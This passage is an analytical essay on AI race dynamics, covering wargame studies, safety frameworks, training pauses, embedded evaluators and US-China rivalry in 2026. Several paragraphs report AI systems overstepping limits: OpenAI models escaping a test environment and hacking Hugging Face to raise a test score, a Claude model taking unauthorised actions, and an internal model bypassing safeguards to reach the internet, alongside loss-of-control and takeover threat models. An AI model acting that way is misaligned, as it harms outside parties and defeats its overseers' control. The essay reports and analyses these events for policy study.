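Teams agreed to slow down, or to build the most advanced AI together, in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one would not. In almost every game, the facilitator also gave the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay the release over safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew about the risks and had argued for safety during the game. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop the release.

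Games with good endings almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the danger early, built trust and then signed treaties with strict checks. Pausing development before AGI and promising the losing country that it would keep its independence also helped. Companies usually cooperated only after a government had taken them over or formed a partnership with them.

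Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games had each result. They relied mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and had filled in record forms for only 17 sessions. The game's design encourages racing. Companies get ahead of governments unless the governments act early, each team has its own victory conditions, and technology advances faster than the designers expected it to in reality. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours, so they won't have to live with a disaster or a broken promise. Running some sessions without victory conditions would show how much of the racing comes from wanting to win a game.

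### From players to companies

An experimenter can run the same race with and without a rival, or with and without inspections, and see what changes, which nobody can do with the real AI industry. But players risk a few pounds at most, and their mistakes hurt nobody outside the game. A victory or a disaster would matter far more to a company, and it isn't obvious whether that would make its leaders more or less careful. Those leaders also chose to enter the race, while experimenters recruited their players, so the leaders may be unusually ambitious or unusually confident that AI is safe.

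For these reasons, the players' 58 percent rate of unsafe choices is almost useless for estimating how often a company would make such choices. A pattern such as copying a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to companies, and researchers could look for it in company records. They would need to know when a company shortened its safety tests, what it knew about its rivals at the time, and whether it had already planned the change.

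## When one AI company holds back, do its rivals follow?

In a multipolar trap, a company that holds back alone loses ground and changes nothing, because its rivals carry on as before. AI companies have tried unilateral restraint several times since 2023, holding back without any assurance that rivals would do the same. Their record is therefore a test of whether they are in such a trap.

Similar behavior among rivals is easy to misread. Two companies that slow down in the same month may both be reacting to the same accident or government request. Companies in a multipolar trap can also copy each other's safety practices, as long as those practices put them at little disadvantage. The most informative case would be one in which a company visibly slowed down and its rivals had no other reason to do the same.

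### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long bet that if one company adopted good safety practices, its rivals would copy them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

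Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen the same thing happen with customers and the media.

A race to the top can work even if rivals don't care about safety. If a safety practice costs $10 million a year and attracts engineers worth $20 million, any company gains by adopting it, whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. But if delaying a new model by several months costs billions, no plausible gain in recruiting will make up for it. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible practices easily but do much less to slow companies down.

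The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own account, in which he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite such a practice because they think they should. Other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Amodei concedes that, although the race to the top works better for a leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Amodei also says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could have set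 an example from second place.

Nobody has measured how much more influence a leading company has, or how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful company that catches up with the leader makes the race more dangerous, unless its example does enough good to outweigh the added danger.

### Promises in writing

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By early 2025 about a dozen companies had similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the elements these policies share.

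Imitation probably explains some of the companies' decisions to publish safety frameworks, but governments also played a part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and several did so only days before it began. OpenAI's framework, which came out three months after Anthropic's, is better evidence of a race to the top than those published to meet a deadline.

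A safety framework is easy to follow until it requires a company to stop, and some companies included exceptions based on what their rivals do. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. AiNews quoted OpenAI as writing that if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce any adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

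These conditions are weaker than they look. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little risk, so each company could honestly say that relaxing its safeguards makes little difference. The fish farmers could say the same about switching off one more filter. If several companies have such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not. It argued that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others pressed ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe (quoted in part in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

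Under its new policy, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that it can't show its next model is safe. It must delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead is gone. In the scenario, it loses perhaps $2 billion in value a day, and its staff probably try the cheapest fixes first.

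Anthropic says it gave up a safeguard because it expected to lose influence otherwise, which is almost exactly an incentive effect. The new rule also treats a lead over rivals as room to work on safety while the lead lasts. A company with no lead has no such room, so the rule gives the least protection in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most danger. Still, a company that simply wanted to go faster could have given the same explanation.

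### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

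The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

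The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and a smaller company, Thinking Machines. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is especially valuable if the race is a stag hunt.

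These signatories were building the technology, whereas many of those who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause worked outside the companies and could only guess what people inside them wanted. The insiders' statement is good evidence that many people in the race value what the race puts at risk, which is one of the conditions for a trap. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a real slowdown, because they asked for the option to slow down later, and most of them don't decide how fast their company goes.

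The companies then slowed some of their own work without waiting for a government. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. On 18 August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and said it wouldn't pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

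Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later, it revealed that it too had paused training some unreleased models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

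These pauses count against the strictest version of the trap, in which no company can stop even briefly and stay competitive. OpenAI put some of its most important work on hold without a promise from anyone else to do the same, and it remained one of the leaders, so frontier companies evidently have some room to pause.

However, the pauses are poor evidence that rivals follow each other. Each company had its own incidents to deal with, and a company can't copy a pause it hasn't heard about. The pauses were also brief. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it would slow down.

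Cautious releases are a more plausible case of imitation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public before eventually releasing it, according to The Next Web. By September, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first. But a company whose model is unusually good at hacking has a reason to limit early access even if no rival has done so.

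### The September appeal

OpenAI's leaders called for restraint before Amodei published his plan. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned two days later. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly.

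That month OpenAI also published a policy text by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). OpenAI said it was willing to work with other frontier companies with or without government support.

Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it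 for alignment research.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only.

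A company caught in a multipolar trap would be expected to act this way. Evaluators take up staff time and see private information, but they need not delay a model, so Anthropic could admit them even if its rivals did not. Limiting its speed might lose it the lead, so it wanted rivals to accept limits too. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Taking the steps in this order would also suit a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

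Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Amodei wanted an exemption from US competition law so that companies could coordinate. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or for new laws before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He later wrote that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that the benefits of pacing would well outweigh the downsides.

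Other leaders also supported the idea:

- Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Earlier in the summer he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to test each other's new models, because they would have an incentive to find faults.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". He had already proposed an industry standards body to test models for risks to national security.
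- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but objected to letting a handful of companies control the process.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join them. He wrote that every company already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, could set its own pace, and faced significant liability if it caused harm. If he is right, there is no trap, because slowing down for safety is also in a company's own interest. But liability can only deter a company from harms that a court could trace to it and that it could afford to pay for, so it does little to prevent a disaster that ruins everyone. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, had signed the July statement, which described the competitive pressure that Zuckerberg played down.

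Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said each company should pace itself until it was confident that its product was good enough for the market. He said no new laws were necessary because "the market forces are already there." Huang sells chips to companies in the race rather than running one of them, and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down.

A company's refusal to slow down matters most when that company is close enough to take the lead. If Meta refuses but is well behind, the leading companies can slow down for a while without losing much ground to it. How long they can do so depends on how quickly Meta could catch up, and a pact among the other companies to slow down would improve its chances.

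### Letting the evaluators in

The promise about evaluators is the best test so far of whether rivals follow, because one company went first and its closest rival publicly agreed to match it. Outside experts quickly tried to make the promise more specific. On 18 September more than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for evaluators to have full control over what they wrote and for their pay not to depend on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

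About a month after its promise, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has office space and company equipment, though Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

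OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Each organisation has a defined task and receives the access OpenAI considers necessary for it. METR, for example, will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

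OpenAI copied the idea within about two months but adopted a weaker version. This fits the race to the top, though a rival may copy only as much of a practice as it needs to get the credit.

Even here, Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. The practice was also less new than it seemed, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta took part, but Zuckerberg later rejected a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that companies accept inspection much more readily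 than limits on their speed.

Companies took longer to agree on how fast to develop AI. In the autumn, Altman explained to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

Meanwhile, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The releases don't prove that the calls for pacing were empty, because Amodei and Altman had promised to go more slowly than they otherwise would, not to stop releasing models. Outsiders can't see how fast they would otherwise have gone. A clearer promise would have named a date or an amount of computing power.

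### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could copy. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), part of the effort was to move more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects.

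The company also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic was pausing model launches and would postpone the training run further if necessary.

This six-week delay is closer to the informative case than anything earlier in the year. It slows the company, its rivals know about it, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

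Rivals know only what Anthropic has told them, though. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of their training. Another reader thought someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were allowed to see the original schedule.

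A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, explained why a worried company might slow down a little but refuse to stop. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it develops AI quickly itself, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then, by its own estimate, make a good outcome less likely.

That conclusion depends on what the rivals do. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 90 percent if everyone slowed down, a figure that is invented, and that rivals follow Anthropic's example with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth it if

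90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) > 80

which means that *p* must be more than two thirds. A company with less confidence in its rivals would keep going, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. A short delay is a smaller gamble, because it uses up only part of a lead and allows the company to see how the others react before it gives up more.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also defended commercial competition, saying that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of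 power.

An essay that appeared within hours is unlikely to have been a considered response to Anthropic's delay. It proposed action for the whole industry, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports no new postponement at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Anthropic's in the summer, all followed incidents at the company that paused. So far, a company's own accidents have predicted when it will slow down better than its rivals' actions have.

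As of 5 December, five days after Anthropic's announcement, it is too early to tell whether any rival will follow. Companies plan large training runs months in advance, and a rival that decided to wait might not say so immediately. If OpenAI or Google postpones a run without an incident of its own, that will be the first good evidence that restraint over speed can spread by example. If they go ahead and Anthropic then cuts its delay short because its lead is disappearing, a multipolar trap will be the better explanation. If Anthropic waits until January, keeps its customers and stays near the front, a six-week delay will have proved less damaging than the companies had feared.

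## Are the United States and China caught in a trap?

Even if every American AI company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies could continue. The Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation often say that domestic rules would make the United States lose ground to its competitors (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). If the Chinese government reasons the same way, the two governments may be in a trap of their own, whatever their companies want.

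### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer look threatening to another. The other state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, so the first state arms further. This can happen even if neither wants a war. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

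One example is the United States' restrictions on selling its best AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Beijing, the restrictions can look like an attempt to keep China weak and a good reason for it to make its own chips. Progress on those chips then gives Washington a reason to tighten the restrictions.

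Rivalry between states differs from competition between companies in three ways. A government can fine a company that breaks an agreement, but no higher authority can punish the United States or China for breaking one. Companies struggle to keep secrets for long because customers, investors and staff move between them, whereas a state can punish people for revealing what its laboratories are doing. And a company that loses may go bankrupt, while a state that falls too far behind may fear for its independence.

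States rarely disappear, so selection matters less among them than fear does. Nuclear weapons also make it less dangerous for either country to fall behind. China can be a year behind in AI without risking invasion, because an invader would have to expect nuclear retaliation. The race is therefore a matter of survival only if AI could remove that protection.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for such a project are also reasons against it.

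They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require military power to grow too quickly for other states to catch up, and the new technology would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. States would have no urgent need to be first without the military advantage, and China would have no reason to race if it didn't understand that advantage.

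Under these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman see three dangers. The first is war. A nuclear-armed state that expects its rival to gain complete dominance may attack the rival's data centres while it still can. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. Hiding the project would be very hard because it would need so much electricity and construction. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't help either, since success would let China keep up and failure would give it more reason to attack.

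The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped its makers' control. It would also probably have improved very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it.

The third danger is a coup in the United States, which would be much easier because whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. Only leaders who objected to this would see it as a reason not to race, and a leader who expected to be in charge might find the prospect attractive.

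Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state may still race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading to either disaster or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers both equally bad, so it accepts a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. However, the example leaves out war. If racing also brought more than an 11 percent chance of a ruinous war, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10 percent.

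Katzke and Futerman model the race as a stag hunt once they include all three dangers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

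The 11 percent figure depends on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Their argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to strengthen a country gradually, through its factories and armed forces, can want to stay ahead without accepting any of the argument. Katzke and Futerman describe this as the dominant view in American politics, and say that keeping a general lead in technology doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But a company developing a more capable general-purpose model may be both maintaining that lead and racing to superintelligence, and the other government would struggle to tell the two apart.

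### Three risks, and some doubts about one of them

Rendall and colleagues also describe three risks of a race, but their list is slightly different. The United States could lose, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack first. Most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. James Fearon, a political scientist whom they cite, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear arsenal. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving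 itself.

War could also come through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure what an AI model adds to military power. Each side might overestimate its strength and expect to win. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computers. Faster weapons would give leaders less time to think, and a weaker country might let a machine decide when to launch nuclear missiles, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system did in part. Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin.

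If leaders don't take superintelligence seriously, an attack to prevent it is less likely, but losing control of it may be more likely. They could still race for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and they wouldn't think the danger was worth slowing down for.

One remedy that Rendall and colleagues propose would work without trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The United States and China each have a similar selfish reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. But some of these methods also make a model more useful, so sharing them could help a rival compete.

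### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that if the United States held back alone, China might build superintelligence anyway. Americans would then face the risk of humans losing control of the AI, with no say in how China managed that risk. If China kept control, its government could use AI to watch and manipulate everyone, and later generations might be unable to remove that government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, also argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

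This argument can succeed even if racing makes disaster more likely. The odds below are invented.

| | Someone loses control of AI | China wins and keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| The United States races | 20% | 10% |
| It holds back alone | 15% | 40% |
| Both hold back, and the agreement mostly works | 5% | 10% |
| Both agree to hold back, but China often cheats | 5% | 30% |

Suppose a Chinese victory would be a fraction *v* as bad as losing control. Racing is then better than holding back alone if 20 + 10*v* is less than 15 + 40*v*, that is, if *v* is more than one sixth. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be even a fifth as bad as human extinction should therefore prefer to race.

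An agreement that mostly works is better than racing for any value of *v*. Even if China often cheats, an agreement is still better unless *v* is above three quarters. The case for racing is therefore strong when the alternative is unilateral restraint, but much weaker when the alternative is an agreement that each side can check.

People have disagreed sharply about *v* before. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite judgment.

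Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American lead would turn out as Aschenbrenner hoped. That outcome required China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either to accept American terms or to be overthrown with bearable losses. Above all, a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that American carelessness gives no reason to expect the Chinese government to be careful.

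### Is China racing to the same place?

A race to superintelligence is different from a race to sell AI or a race to put it to work. A country can win either of the last two without building the most capable model.

Chinese policy has mostly emphasised putting AI to work. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

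Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described it as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. This doesn't show that the Chinese state shares the goal, but the state could take over or direct Alibaba's work if it later adopted it.

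Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. That comparison probably understates China's effort, because it leaves out government funding and much of large companies' internal spending. The gap in performance between the two countries' models is much smaller. The same report found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking based on users' votes fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones.

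A gap of a few months doesn't show what China is aiming for, because a country could stay that close either by trying its hardest to win or, if it wanted only useful, cheap AI, by learning from American advances. Chip purchases are a slightly better clue. A state in a desperate hurry would buy every good chip it could get, even while developing its own. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, and was building its own supply instead. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. China therefore seems to be preparing for a long competition. However, Chinese organisations could rent computing power in data centres abroad, so they may have needed the H200 less than the orders suggest.

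American behaviour has been inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but note that his government repeatedly loosened its chip controls. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the future would hardly let its rival buy the chips to build one. Both governments clearly want to be strong in AI, but there is little public evidence that either has organised its policy around reaching superintelligence first. The companies, particularly the American ones, fit that description better.

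### The missile gap

Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviets had launched the first satellite in 1957, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. That September, after studying new satellite photographs, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

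The correction didn't end the arms race. The United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union began a huge build-up of its own. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, explained in 1967 that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more. Because the Americans couldn't be sure of Soviet plans, they insured against the worst case. He said that with more accurate information about those plans, they would not have needed such a large arsenal.

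Most people today agree that the United States is ahead, so nobody needs to exaggerate the quality of Chinese models to justify an American race. The uncertainty is about China's plans, which satellite photographs and benchmark scores can't show. McNamara's reasoning would therefore apply even if China isn't racing now, because it has the engineers and the industry to start. If the United States speeds up as a precaution, Chinese leaders may decide to do the same.

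The missile gap also benefited some groups, including the US Air Force and the companies that built its missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese AI race comes from the technology industry, which gains from lighter regulation and more public money. That is a reason to check the industry's claims, though a company can also profit from a true warning.

### Talking while competing

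Trump's statements about AI risk changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Early in November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A leader caught in a security dilemma would set the condition about China, but so might a leader who opposed regulation for other reasons. An offer to limit both countries equally would help distinguish these motives, but Trump has not made one publicly.

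Xi Jinping, China's president, has taken a more measured tone and says AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position, since the country that is behind has the most to gain if the leader slows down.

US and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel didn't survive the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. Before Xi's September visit to Washington, economic officials from both sides met in New York and discussed warning each other early about AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI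 incident reporting channel*.

At the end of that visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The channel deals with one part of the security dilemma, the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the American government was responsible. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns of this kind of mistake. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow cooperation where both countries face the same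 risk.

A warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a real attacker would also claim that its AI had malfunctioned. The channel would work better if each side had a record of reporting real accidents promptly, with enough technical detail for the other to check. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

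Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. It would also be hard for either side to tell whether a human or an AI had made a decision inside the other's headquarters.

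These agreements address accidents and the use of weapons, but do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations could rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to stay ahead.

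## Do AI leaders race because they want to?

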